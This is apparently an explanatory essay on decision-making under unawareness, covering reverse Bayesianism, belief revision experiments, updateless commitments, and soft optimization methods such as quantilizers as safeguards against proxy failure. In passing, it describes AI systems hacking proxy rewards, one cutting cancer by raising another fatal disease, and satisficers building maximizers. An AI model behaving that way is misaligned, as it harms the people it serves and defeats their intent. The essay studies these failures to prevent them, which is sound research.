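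A very high proxy reward may be a sign that an option is novel. As the survey of reward hacking found, strong optimization moves a model towards outputs that were rare in its grader's training data. A designer could therefore give more of the catch-all probability to options that score higher than anything people have checked. The weights would then depend on a general pattern in how proxies fail, so nobody would have to foresee the particular failure.

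Some economists doubt that a single number is justified for the probability of what has not been thought of. In *Ambiguity and Awareness*, Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020) imagine a policy-maker choosing between a cheap hygiene campaign and a costly quarantine during an epidemic. The quarantine has an 80% chance of working. Where people comply well with advice, the campaign always worked in one country's trial but only half the time in another's. The difference is due to household size, which she has not thought of.

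She could guess how closely her own country resembles each of the others and take a weighted average. If w is the weight on the country where the campaign always worked, its chance of success is

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.5

which is above 80% if w is more than 0.6. Her choice of the likelier remedy then depends on whether she guesses 0.5 or 0.7. Grant and colleagues object that such weights "are just guesses" and that she couldn't defend them to the public or to a colleague who had guessed differently. They would have her say only that the probability is between 50% and 100%. If she later thinks of household size and learns how common small households are, the range narrows to a single figure.

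Reporting the range is more honest than reporting the average, but she can't use it to choose a remedy, because 80% lies inside it. The range also depends on luck. If both trials had been run in countries with small households, their results would have agreed, and she would have had no sign that anything was missing.

### Thinking longer, or ignoring the problem

A recent dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum concerns people who want to do the most good for everyone, including in the distant future. DiGiovanni, whose essays prompted the dispute, argues that new considerations have often reversed earlier verdicts about which actions do good, so we should expect undiscovered ones to do the same. He concludes that the actions' expected values are too imprecise to compare and that we should suspend judgment.

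Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, replies that people often have the relevant facts and just haven't put them together. For example, someone may know that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals mean more days of factory farming per calorie, without noticing that a campaign against beef could therefore increase the total. More thinking can fix this, and West offers a way to tell when to stop. Let v be the current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let R be the total squared movement that the agent expects in this estimate if it keeps thinking. If the agent can't predict the direction of its own changes of mind, the chance that the verdict will be reversed is at most

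1 / (1 + v² / R)

With R = 1, this is 50% if v is 1, 10% if v is 3 and about 1% if v is 10. West expects people to think of the most important considerations first, at least in their own judgment, so R should fall as they go on. The chess program Stockfish uses a similar rule, searching longer if its choice of best move has recently changed.

One commenter objected that chess programs can rely on their rules of thumb because they have trained on huge numbers of games, whereas we can't assume the future will resemble the past in the same way. West answered that the inequality holds for any distribution, but accepted that the same is not true of the estimate of R.

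This limitation is serious in the case of the thousand plans. Nothing the agent knows counts against plan 1000, so it would estimate R at almost zero and conclude that a reversal was almost impossible. West's method can help an agent work out what follows from what it already knows. It might have helped the conservationist, who could have asked what else a moth might eat. But West does not claim that the agent's information is good, and the agent in the thousand-plans case has no information about the harm.

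Others in the dispute would largely ignore unawareness because they think good decisions are otherwise impossible. They propose starting with a prior on which two actions usually differ little in value, by no more than one person's life might vary. Suppose this prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A speculative argument that an action will do 1,000 units of good, give or take 1,000, then raises the action's expected value by only about 0.001, while a careful measurement of 1 unit, give or take 0.1, raises it by 0.99.

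This prior protects an agent from being swayed by every far-fetched argument, but to make decisions easier, it assumes that large unforeseen effects are rare. Under this prior, a difference of 20 between two plans is twenty standard deviations from the average. The agent would therefore treat a harm of that size from plan 1000 as practically impossible and choose plan 1000.

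## Third answer: enlarging the model when something new is discovered

An agent can also use the model it has and enlarge it when it discovers a new possibility. People usually do this, and it spares the agent from listing every possibility in advance or putting a number on the ones it hasn't thought of. But the agent has to notice that something is missing and then decide how to divide its probability between the old possibilities and the new one.

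### Noticing that the model is wrong

The agent that watched a coin land heads 70% of the time considered only a 40% or a 90% chance of heads. In 50 tosses it would typically see 15 tails. A coin with a 90% chance of heads gives 15 or more tails about once in 14,000 sets of 50 tosses, and a coin with a 40% chance gives 15 or fewer about once in 60,000. Anyone who looked at both figures would suspect that neither hypothesis is right.

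Looking for improbable data is not enough, because every long record is improbable. Even if the agent knew the true chance of heads, any particular sequence of 35 heads and 15 tails would have a probability of about 1 in 18 trillion. Statisticians therefore use a *posterior predictive check*. They choose a summary of the data, such as the number of tails, generate many imaginary data sets from the fitted model, and count how often the summary is at least as extreme as in the real data.

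The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that checks like this are central to good Bayesian practice, although they are not part of Bayesian updating. On their account, a statistician uses Bayes' rule to work out what a model implies, tests those implications against the data, and changes the model if it fails. The statistician then learns partly by rejecting models, much as Karl Popper said of science, and not only by moving probability among hypotheses.

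A check can find only errors that show up in the summary it uses. Counting tails won't expose a coin that lands in a regular pattern but produces the expected number of tails. A failed check doesn't supply the missing hypothesis either. The food inspector whose five dishes all tested positive could see that something was odd, but she still had to think of contaminated test strips herself. In the thousand-plans example, the model passes every check until the agent tries plan 1000.

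### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed the best-known rule for what to do after a discovery. Savage took the states of the world as given, but in their theory the agent builds them from the acts and consequences it knows about. A state specifies what every act would lead to. If the conservationist knows two acts and two consequences, she has four states:

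| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | cactus goes | cactus goes | cactus stays | cactus stays |
| Uproot by hand | cactus goes | cactus stays | cactus goes | cactus stays |

With m acts and n consequences, there are n^m states. If she discovers a third consequence, such as the loss of native plants, the number rises from 2² = 4 to 3² = 9, and the nine include the four old states. If she instead discovers a third act, such as spraying, the number rises from 4 to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two according to what spraying would do.

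She may also discover that an act can have a consequence she had thought impossible for it, even though she already knew of both. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors knew about yellow fever, but not that the bowls were breeding the mosquitoes that carried it. In the theory, this kind of discovery raises the probability of some existing states above zero, without adding new ones. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

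The theory assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility both before and after the discovery. Further axioms connect its preferences at the two times:

- **Invariant risk preferences:** the agent ranks lotteries with known odds over the old consequences as it did before.
- **Awareness consistency:** when a new consequence turns up, take two acts that now lead to the same results in all the new states. The agent ranks them as it did when it knew only the old states.
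- **Projection consistency:** when a new act turns up and splits the old states, the agent ranks bets on the old states as it did before.

Awareness consistency resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, since it tells the agent to ignore the states in which two acts agree. Karni and Vierø prove that an agent satisfies the axioms exactly when its utilities for the old consequences stay the same and its probabilities for any two old states s and t keep their ratio:

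P⁺(s) / P⁺(t) = P(s) / P(t)

Here P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it. Suppose two cases have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent gives a newly discovered case 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old cases, so they get 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. This is called "reverse Bayesianism" because a Bayesian update reverses the change. If the agent later learns that the new case is false, Bayes' rule divides 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 and returns the original 0.6 and 0.4.

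The rule does not say where the 0.2 comes from. If the new case gets ε, the old cases get 0.6 × (1 − ε) and 0.4 × (1 − ε), and any ε between 0 and 1 satisfies the axioms. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism has the same gap, because Savage's theory doesn't tell anyone what prior to start with either. That is a fair comparison, but the missing number can decide what the agent does. The conservationist expected 8.5 from releasing the moth. Suppose she now thinks of a case in which it eats native plants, worth −40, and gives it ε. Releasing the moth is worth

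(1 − ε) × 8.5 − 40 × ε = 8.5 − 48.5 × ε

which is 3.65 if ε is 0.1 and −1.2 if ε is 0.2. She can follow the rule perfectly and still not know whether to release the moth.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, explain how to assign probabilities to new states when the results of different acts are independent, as they think is likely for drilling for gas by fracking and importing it by ship. Suppose a planner believes that fracking never contaminates groundwater and that imports have a 10% chance of causing a fire. If she then learns that fracking contaminates groundwater 20% of the time, the probability of neither harm is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, of a fire alone 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, of contamination alone 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and of both 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Independence determines how the 20% is spread over the new states, but the 20% itself has to come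 from elsewhere. Independence also fails when the risks of two acts depend on a common factor, as the chances of catching HIV from a shared needle and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is.

### Cases where the ratios should change

Anna Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) presents two stories with the same numbers that seem to call for different revisions. In one, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. She hears singing in the shower and gives a probability of 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob, and therefore also 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. If the probabilities of "Bob" and "a tenant" keep their old ratio, they must stay equal, so the other tenant gets zero. It seems more reasonable to lower the landlord and Bob equally, say to 0.4 each,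 and give the other tenant 0.2. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises to 0.6.

In the other story, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so he assigns a probability of 0.5 each to heads, tails and the lion. Then he learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The same treatment would lower heads to 0.4 and raise tails to 0.6, which is absurd, because a new picture doesn't make a coin more likely to land on that side. Heads and tails should stay at 0.5, and the probability assigned to Stonehenge should come out of the lion's 0.5.

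Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule can fit both stories, because the old probabilities are identical. She suggests looking instead at the attitudes people already have to possibilities they aren't consciously considering. A guest on her first visit to a communal flat would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend who had stayed there many times would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, but their dispositions differed, and these could guide how they revise their probabilities. This explains people's reactions well but is less help in designing an agent, since someone would have to find out what dispositions the agent has or give it suitable ones.

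Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe cases where a new possibility is evidence about the old ones. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. He concludes that they are having an affair and are not just friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning his surprise birthday party. He should now think an affair less likely relative to friendship, which changes the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities he had already considered.

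That case adds a possibility to the list, but Steele and Stefánsson think the rule can also fail when a discovery only divides the old possibilities. A filmgoer thinks that tonight's foreign film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose something easy, and she associates easy dialogue with thrillers. With some illustrative numbers, she might first divide her probability like this:

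| | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy dialogue | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Hard dialogue | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each genre still has 0.5. But once she considers the owner and raises the probability of easy dialogue from 0.6 to 0.9, the probability of a thriller becomes

0.9 × (0.4 / 0.6) + 0.1 × (0.1 / 0.4) = 0.625

The philosopher Richard Bradley, who defends the rule for cases like this, argues that finding one's categories too coarse is not in itself a reason to change their probabilities. He would keep each genre at 0.5. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the discovery can complete an inference. The filmgoer already knew what the owner was like, but she couldn't apply this to the dialogue until it occurred to her that its difficulty could vary.

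They also consider a weaker principle, *Awareness Rigidity*, which requires the agent's probabilities to be the same as before on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true. This is compatible with the surprise party case. But when a discovery only divides old possibilities, one of the old possibilities is certain to be true, so the principle again requires every old probability to stay the same and fails in the film case. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general way to separate the beliefs a discovery affects from those it doesn't. They would keep the ratio rule only for pairs of propositions on which the discovery has no bearing.

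### Separating the discovery from the evidence

Defenders of the rule can say that the filmgoer first adds easy and hard dialogue to her model without changing the odds on the genres, and then revises those odds using what she knows about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial because she learns nothing between the two steps.

Evan Piermont's *extended Bayesianism*, from *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), gives the two steps a formal basis. The agent extends its prior to the richer set of possibilities, then conditions on any information that came with the discovery. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case where the second step changes nothing. This seems useful for designing an agent, even if the steps don't match how people think, because the designer must say what evidence justifies changing the old ratios.

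Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently, by having the agent decide how its old possibilities correspond to its new ones before it assigns any new probabilities. In the flat, the guest can treat the other tenant as a case alongside Bob and the landlord, and keep the ratio between those two. With the coin, "tails" carries over whole and then divides into lion and Stonehenge. A reformulated ratio rule can then give the right answer in both stories. Roussos's model leaves the choice of correspondence to the agent, although he recommends disturbing its earlier reasoning about the possibilities as little as possible. This moves the difficulty from assigning probabilities to structuring the model, where it is at least easier to see.

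A program could get the missing ε from a rule about how often new things appear. Burkhard Schipper's *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) studies an agent that samples objects of kinds it has never heard of. The agent can't have beliefs about a particular unknown kind, but it can have beliefs about whether the next object will be of a new kind. Statisticians have long used rules for this, for example to estimate how many species remain undiscovered. One such rule, due to Warren Ewens, assigns probability θ / (n + θ) to a new kind after n draws, and k / (n + θ) to a kind already seen k times. The constant θ reflects how much novelty the agent expects.

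Suppose θ is 1 and a naturalist has caught three moths of one species and two of another. For the next moth, she assigns probabilities of 3/6 and 2/6 to the known species and 1/6 to a new one. If that moth belongs to a new species, the probabilities become 3/7 and 2/7 for the old species, 1/7 for the one just found and 1/7 for another new one. The two old species keep their ratio of 3 to 2, as reverse Bayesianism requires, and the rule also sets the probability of the species just found. But the rule works because the moths arrive in no special order, so past catches are a fair guide to future ones. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest proxy reward doesn't sample this way, because it seeks out unusual cases.

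De Canson holds that orthodox Bayesianism can instead treat every discovery as a division of possibilities the agent already had, including a catch-all for "something else."

### What the usual arguments for updating can prove

Philosophers have several arguments that a rational person should follow Bayes' rule when she gets new evidence. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, applies six of these arguments to discoveries and finds that they no longer all support the same rule.

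According to two of the arguments, planning to follow Bayes' rule has the highest expected value, measured by either the quality of decisions or the accuracy of beliefs. To calculate this, a person has to know what she would learn in each possible world. She can't know this for a discovery, because the worlds she can describe don't specify what she will think of next, so these arguments put no limit on her new beliefs. Another two arguments use her old beliefs to compare possible new beliefs directly. They require her to keep every old probability if a discovery only divides old possibilities, but they give no guidance if it adds new ones, because her old beliefs don't cover all the cases.

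Pettigrew thinks it is too strict to require people to keep every old probability. Suppose someone knows nothing about Jan's politics and gives a probability of 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. She then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, classical liberals and ordoliberals. She may reasonably decide that she would have given each of the four positions 1/4 if she had known this from the start. Her probability that Jan is a liberal then rises from 1/3 to 1/2. On Pettigrew's view, people have to obey their old probabilities only while they still see the world through them. A discovery can make them stop seeing it that way, but no rule of rationality determines when this happens.

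A discovery can also show that the old probabilities were flawed. She gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3, so for each one she would pay £1 for a bet that returns £3 if Jan holds it. If she buys all three bets, she breaks even if Jan holds any of the three positions, but loses £3 if Jan is a leftist, which hadn't occurred to her. Once she knows that Jan could be a leftist, she has a reason to lower at least some of her old probabilities.

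The remaining two arguments support a principle that applies before the discovery. *Awareness Reflection*, in its full form, tells an agent that expects its awareness to grow to give each proposition now the average of the probabilities it expects to give it later. Suppose the conservationist gives 0.9 to the moth eating cactus, but she is about to meet an ecologist who may point out things she has missed. She thinks her probability after the meeting is equally likely to be 0.65 or 0.95, for an average of 0.8. A bookmaker can exploit the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 with two deals that look fair to her:

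1. Before the meeting, she pays 0.90 for a ticket worth 1 if the moth eats cactus. Afterwards the bookmaker buys it back at her new price, so she loses 0.25 if that is 0.65 and gains 0.05 if it is 0.95.
2. She also bets 0.15 at even odds that her new probability will be 0.65.

If it is 0.65, she gets −0.25 + 0.15 = −0.10. If it is 0.95, she gets 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10. She loses 0.10 either way, which is the gap between her current probability and the average of her later ones. This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. She could have avoided it by starting at 0.8.

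The argument requires her to have probabilities for her own later opinions. Pettigrew's version, the Weak Reflection Principle, requires only that her present probabilities be some weighted average of those she might end up with. He points out that this rules out very little. Someone who is evenly split between Jan being on the left and on the right could plan to lower the probability of left to 5/12 if she learns of a distinction on the left, and to lower the probability of right to 5/12 if she learns of one on the right. This is bizarre, but the principle allows it because her two possible probabilities for left, 5/12 and 7/12, average to one half.

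The full principle is still useful in practice. If an agent's past discoveries have mostly counted against its best-looking plans, it should expect the next one to do the same, and should lower its estimates of those plans' value now, even without knowing what the next discovery will be.

### Experiments with urns and marbles

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people keep the old ratios. In their first experiment, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn that held 36 balls worth 190 tokens each and 24 worth 80. Without being told these numbers, they estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then showed them that a second urn contained a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, and tipped its 15 balls into the first. The participants gave new estimates without knowing how many balls had been added.

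The true probabilities of the two old prizes went from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.48 and 0.32, with 0.20 for the new prize, as in the example above. Participants lowered their estimates for the old prizes but kept the ratio between them roughly constant. In three of the four versions of the experiment, the ratio did not change significantly. In the fourth, which had the high prize and a warning that new prizes might appear, one test found a change, but most of the shifts were small, and a second method favoured a constant ratio in all four versions.

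The warning had little effect on what people said they expected. Before the second urn appeared, 182 of the 193 warned participants gave estimates for the two known prizes that added up to exactly 100%. Yet they asked for more to sell their chance to draw from the urn, about 135 to 138 tokens on average, compared with 110 among those told there were only two prizes. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope about the unknown. They add that asking people for a selling price tends to make them value uncertain prospects more highly, so the apparent hope may partly come from the method.

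In their second experiment, 174 participants at Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns that held two, three or four colours. After every draw they estimated how many of the 100 marbles were of each colour, and how many were of colours they hadn't yet seen. None of nine tests found a significant change in the ratios after a new colour appeared, once the researchers allowed for running several tests. Many participants simply left their old estimates alone, perhaps because a button let them fill in their previous answer. About a third still expected an unseen colour after 30 draws. (The researchers had planned for 300 participants, but the COVID-19 pandemic stopped them, which they had not foreseen.)

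In the first experiment the ratio rule is clearly correct, because the old balls are still in the urn when the new ones arrive. The surprise party and the film are harder cases because the discovery bears on the old comparison. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), partly addresses such cases. When participants knew that the whole regime might have changed, they eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one. People seem to keep the old ratios when they have reason to think the old situation still holds, rather than as a fixed habit.

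### Programs that discover new actions

Computer scientists have built the same idea into learning programs. In 2010 Joseph Halpern, Nan Rong and Ashutosh Saxena studied a program that starts with an incomplete list of the actions open to it. Each turn, it can take an action on the list or explore, which may reveal another. They worked out when such a program can learn to act nearly as well as if it had started with the full list. The answer depends on how quickly the chance of a discovery falls as exploration keeps failing.

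Suppose one useful action is still hidden, and the chance of finding it on attempt t is 1/(t + 1). The chance of having failed T times in a row is then

1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

which shrinks to zero, so a program that keeps exploring is sure to find the action eventually. If the chance on attempt t is instead 1/(t + 1)², the probability of never finding it is one half, and no method of learning can do anything about that. The program also can't tell from a long run of failures whether it has found everything or is just unlucky.

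Craig Innes and Alex Lascarides extended this work in 2019 to programs that may also be unaware of relevant variables, such as a feature of the soil that affects a crop. Their program learns from its own experience and from an expert. When it discovers a new variable or action, it keeps what it has learned instead of starting again. They proved that it converges on nearly optimal behaviour, and in their experiments keeping the old information made learning faster. This is a practical argument for something like reverse Bayesianism, even though reverse Bayesianism can't be right in every case.

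Halpern returned to the subject in 2026 with Piermont and Vierø, in a model whose agent puts a value on surprise. The guarantees from 2010 and 2019 concern how well a program eventually acts, but they don't limit its losses before then. If the program permanently breaks something while exploring, what it has learned may no longer be useful.

### Commitments made before the discovery

Some decision theorists favour *updateless* agents, which choose the policy that looks best at the start and stick to it, even when later evidence favours a different action. This can help in bargaining, because other agents can't profit by manoeuvring them into giving way. But an agent may discover something important only after committing to its policy. Recent work on this problem stems from the worry that early AI systems could rush into commitments to gain an advantage over one another.

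Suppose Alice plays chicken against a predictor who knows her policy and moves first. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she drives on, −1 if she swerves and the predictor drives on, and −10 if they crash. If she is committed to driving on no matter what, a sensible predictor will swerve, so this commitment is her best policy as long as she believes that every predictor is sensible. Then she sees the predictor driving straight at her, and it occurs to her that some predictors may be crazy and never swerve.

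A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps to its policy and crashes, while an *open-minded* one asks what prior it should have had at the start, if it had thought of crazy predictors, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. Simply updating on what it has seen would throw away the advantage of committing. If Alice thinks she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 0.2, driving on regardless would have been worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2. Swerving if the predictor drives on would have been worth −1, because a sensible predictor would predict this and drive on too. So she swerves. If she thought the right prior was below 0.1, she would keep driving.

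Open-mindedness can be exploited. A sensible predictor that knows Alice is open-minded can drive straight at her to make her think of crazy predictors, and she then gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Under a more guarded version of the proposal, the agent keeps a commitment whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable in this way. Alice would then drive on, even if a crazy predictor is heading towards her. No policy can always be both best under the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. The proposal favors the exploitable version, since the guarded one can require an agent to follow a policy it now thinks was a mistake from the start. That seems right when the missing possibility is a crash, but anyone who can choose what the agent thinks of, and when, could exploit it.

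### Surprises that come too late

Revision works best when an agent makes the same kind of decision many times and can survive its mistakes. Suppose the agent with the thousand plans has to choose a plan every day. On the first day it chooses plan 1000 and gets −19. It then adds the harm to its model and chooses plan 999 every day after that, getting 0.999 each time. By day 39 its total is higher than the expected total from picking a plan at random every day. After a year, the first day's loss hardly affects its average.

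If the harm is permanent, or ends the series of decisions, the agent gets −19 and revising the model comes too late to help. Better rules for revising don't solve this, because they apply only after the discovery. The agent needs to make the discovery before it acts, perhaps by running a small trial, but it must first have a reason to think the trial is worth running.

Suppose the conservationist could first keep some moths in a fenced plot for a year, which would reduce the value of the outcome by 1. If she is sure that her two cases cover everything, the trial only lowers the value of releasing the moth from 8.5 to 7.5, so she skips it. Now suppose she assigns a probability of 0.1 to a permanent harm she can't describe, worth −100. Releasing the moth at once is then worth 0.9 × 8.5 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.35. If the trial would reveal the harm, she could go back to uprooting when it did, so running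 the trial before deciding is worth 0.9 × 8.5 − 1 = 6.65. The trial is better than immediate release if she gives such a harm any probability above 1%.

An agent that plans to revise its model therefore still needs to assign some probability to the unforeseen if it is to investigate before it acts. The harm also has to appear in the trial. For example, a moth that eats native plants only when the cactus runs out could spend a year in the trial plot without eating any native plants.

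## Fourth answer: optimizing less hard

The first three answers improve an agent's beliefs and then let it take whichever action looks best. Soft optimization keeps the same beliefs but has the agent settle for an action that scores well, even if another scores higher. Its supporters need to show that this protects people from harms the agent hasn't thought of, and does so better than maximizing a careful average of many possible rewards.

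### Averaging over candidate rewards

Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that averaging is not enough, because an average of slightly wrong rewards is still slightly wrong. The average may be closer to the truth than the individual rewards are, so an agent could optimize it harder before it failed, but Demski expects it to fail about as badly in the end.

The usual defence of averaging is that an agent that has expressed all its uncertainty as probabilities can do no better than maximize expected value. Demski and the *AISC team report* (2023) on soft optimization both accept this for an agent whose probabilities are right. But a real program has only a distribution that its designers hope is good enough. Without realizability, Bayes' rule may never correct that distribution, as with the agent that kept buying overpriced tickets. Even an agent with an excellent record has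 little experience of the extreme scores it reaches by optimizing hard.

The true reward can also lose out when it is on the list. Suppose it has a probability of 0.4, three other candidates have 0.2 each, and every candidate runs from 0 to 1:

| | Probability | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the other three | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.58 | 0.60 |

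The agent chooses plan B, which is the worst possible plan by the true reward, even though it considers that reward twice as likely as any other. If the true reward has weight w, lowering its score from 1 to 0 lowers the average by w, and the other candidates can raise the average by at most 1 − w. Such a swap is ruled out only if w is above one half. Demski expects most real cases to be better than this, because plausible candidates all have to fit the same evidence about what people want and so will tend to agree, but he doesn't know how to turn that into a guarantee.

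Stuart Armstrong replied that realizability is less of a problem for his method. He defines a person's preferences as whatever a certain procedure constructs from observations of that person, given some assumptions about how behaviour reveals values. If the set of candidates is large enough, it contains the result by definition. This secures realizability, but if the assumptions are poor, the agent can find the "true" reward and still produce an outcome people hate. Demski answered that he would rather have a method that works without realizability, partly because people don't exactly have a utility function, and partly because a practical program may have to use a smaller set of candidates.

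Armstrong also pointed out that the one-half threshold assumes a true reward that is roughly linear in resources. If people would lose a great deal whenever any one important thing went missing, and the agent knows this, then maximizing the average makes it careful. He had worked through an example in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). An agent has 1,000 units to spend on 1,005 variables, and spending x on a variable raises it from 0 to √x. It knows that people care about 5 of the variables, and about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Suppose that 40 of the uncertain variables cost 40 times as much to raise. The agent then sets the variables to these levels:

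| What the agent maximizes | 5 known variables | 960 ordinary uncertain ones | 40 costly uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 5 known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected average of the 105 that matter | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 that matter | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

In the last row the agent maximizes expected utility and neglects nothing. It can do this because somebody gave it a complete list of 1,005 variables. Armstrong raises this difficulty himself in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), where he accepts that Goodhart's law will always be a problem when key variables are missing. For example, an agent whose target includes only world GDP and human survival will never give any weight to whether people are happy.

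Armstrong thinks it can be right to neglect a less likely reward. *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) describes a robot that earns reward for every turn it spends in the correct one of two squares. It assigns a slightly higher probability to the left-hand square, so it stays there forever. Someone who wanted it in the right-hand square, but didn't know beforehand which square it would favour, would still approve of the policy of staying in the favoured square, because walking back and forth wastes turns. If each further turn in a square is worth a little less than the one before, the robot keeps returning to both. Armstrong concludes that we needn't worry unduly about maximizing an average of candidate rewards if they are on comparable scales, the average allows for diminishing returns, and the ideal reward is among them without an unfairly low probability. He thinks the last condition is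 the hardest to ensure.

Armstrong and Demski agree about missing variables but differ over the remedy. Armstrong would have the agent add variables as it learns more, a form of the third answer. Demski doubts that representing uncertainty can ever justify unlimited optimization, and is drawn to methods that let an agent optimize harder when it knows more about the reward.

Armstrong challenges such methods in general by arguing that if someone has a good reason to think caution will help, the designers can put that reason into the probabilities and utilities, where the agent can weigh it against other gains. A cautious rule that ignores trade-offs can have terrible results. For example, an agent that maximizes the worst-off variable will give up any amount of everything else for a tiny chance of raising that one. A commenter replied with the example of a driver crossing a minefield. If an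 opponent predicts which route the driver will prefer and then lays the mines, the driver should choose a route at random, but no fixed probabilities for the mines would give the driver a reason to do that. Demski likewise thinks that an agent needs to randomize when something is working against its proxy.

### Stopping when things get worse

An agent could also maximize its proxy only until the results start to deteriorate. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls this "chill optimization". Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y equally, and resources allow any combination with

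2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

where neither can fall below zero. An agent that measures only happiness ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. If it starts from 3 and 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts from 2 and 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so even complete neglect of beauty does some good. Neth proves that full maximization leaves people worse off than before if some unmeasured feature is now above its minimum and every feasible outcome that minimizes it is worse than the present.

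If happiness and beauty both start at 3, a chill optimizer can raise happiness to about 3.58 before it has to reduce beauty, which brings the total to 6.58. When it goes further, the total starts to fall, so it stops, and the designers look for a better proxy.

This requires somebody to know whether the true value is rising or falling, but not by how much. Neth admits this is hard when the effects are delayed or when other events are also changing the true value. The decline must also be gentle enough to notice and survive, but in the example of the thousand plans there is no warning before the loss of 20.

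### The quantilizer

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a method that needs no warning. A *quantilizer* starts with a base policy, which assigns probability D(a) to each action a. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked actions whose base-policy probabilities add up to q, and picks one at random in proportion to D(a). Each action it keeps therefore becomes 1/q times as likely, and the rest get a probability of zero. If the cut-off falls in the middle of an action, that action gets whatever probability remains. With q = 1 the quantilizer follows the base policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that chooses only among actions the base policy might take.

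If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) keeps the inequality, and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

So the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. The proof doesn't depend on what the cost is, so it can be a harm to which the agent assigns zero probability, or one that nobody has thought of. The true reward doesn't have to be in the hypothesis space, because the proof uses the agent's hypotheses only to rank the actions. The designers need only a reason to believe that the base policy does little harm on average.

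With the thousand plans and q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from plans 901 to 1000. Their mean score is 0.9505. It picks plan 1000 one time in a hundred, so the expected harm is 20/100 = 0.2, which is exactly ten times the base policy's 0.02. The total is 0.7505. Other values of q give these results:

| Fraction q | Mean score | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base policy) | 0.5005 | 0.02 | 0.4805 |
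| 0.2 | 0.9005 | 0.1 | 0.8005 |
| 0.1 | 0.9505 | 0.2 | 0.7505 |
| 0.01 | 0.9955 | 2 | −1.0045 |
| 0.001 (the maximizer) | 1 | 20 | −19 |

The best fraction here is 0.2. A designer could find it without knowing about plan 1000, because the calculation requires only the scores and the base policy's average unforeseen harm of 0.02. The designer could roughly estimate that average from a record of how familiar ways of acting have turned out.

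This protection would lower the expected value if the harm were equally likely to fall on any of the thousand plans. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then have an expected value of 0.9505 − 0.02 = 0.9305, compared with the maximizer's 0.98. The quantilizer also chooses plan 1000 with probability 1/100, ten times the base policy's probability, which is far too high if plan 1000 would end the world.

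No rule with the same protection earns a higher expected score than a quantilizer. To keep its expected cost within 1/q times the base policy's for every possible cost function, a rule must give each action at most 1/q times its base probability, since the whole cost might fall on that one action. A quantilizer maximizes expected score under that limit by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, starting with the best, until none is left to assign.

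*New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example of the behaviour quantilizing should prevent. A program told to reduce cancer might find that it can do so by increasing some other fatal disease. If the base policy describes what people are likely to do, this plan is extremely improbable under it, and a quantilizer will hardly ever choose it. Quantilizing also answers an old objection to *satisficing*, the policy of accepting any action that is good enough. A satisficer might build a powerful maximizer to do its work, since that would certainly be good enough, but a quantilizer with this base policy will rarely build one if people rarely would.

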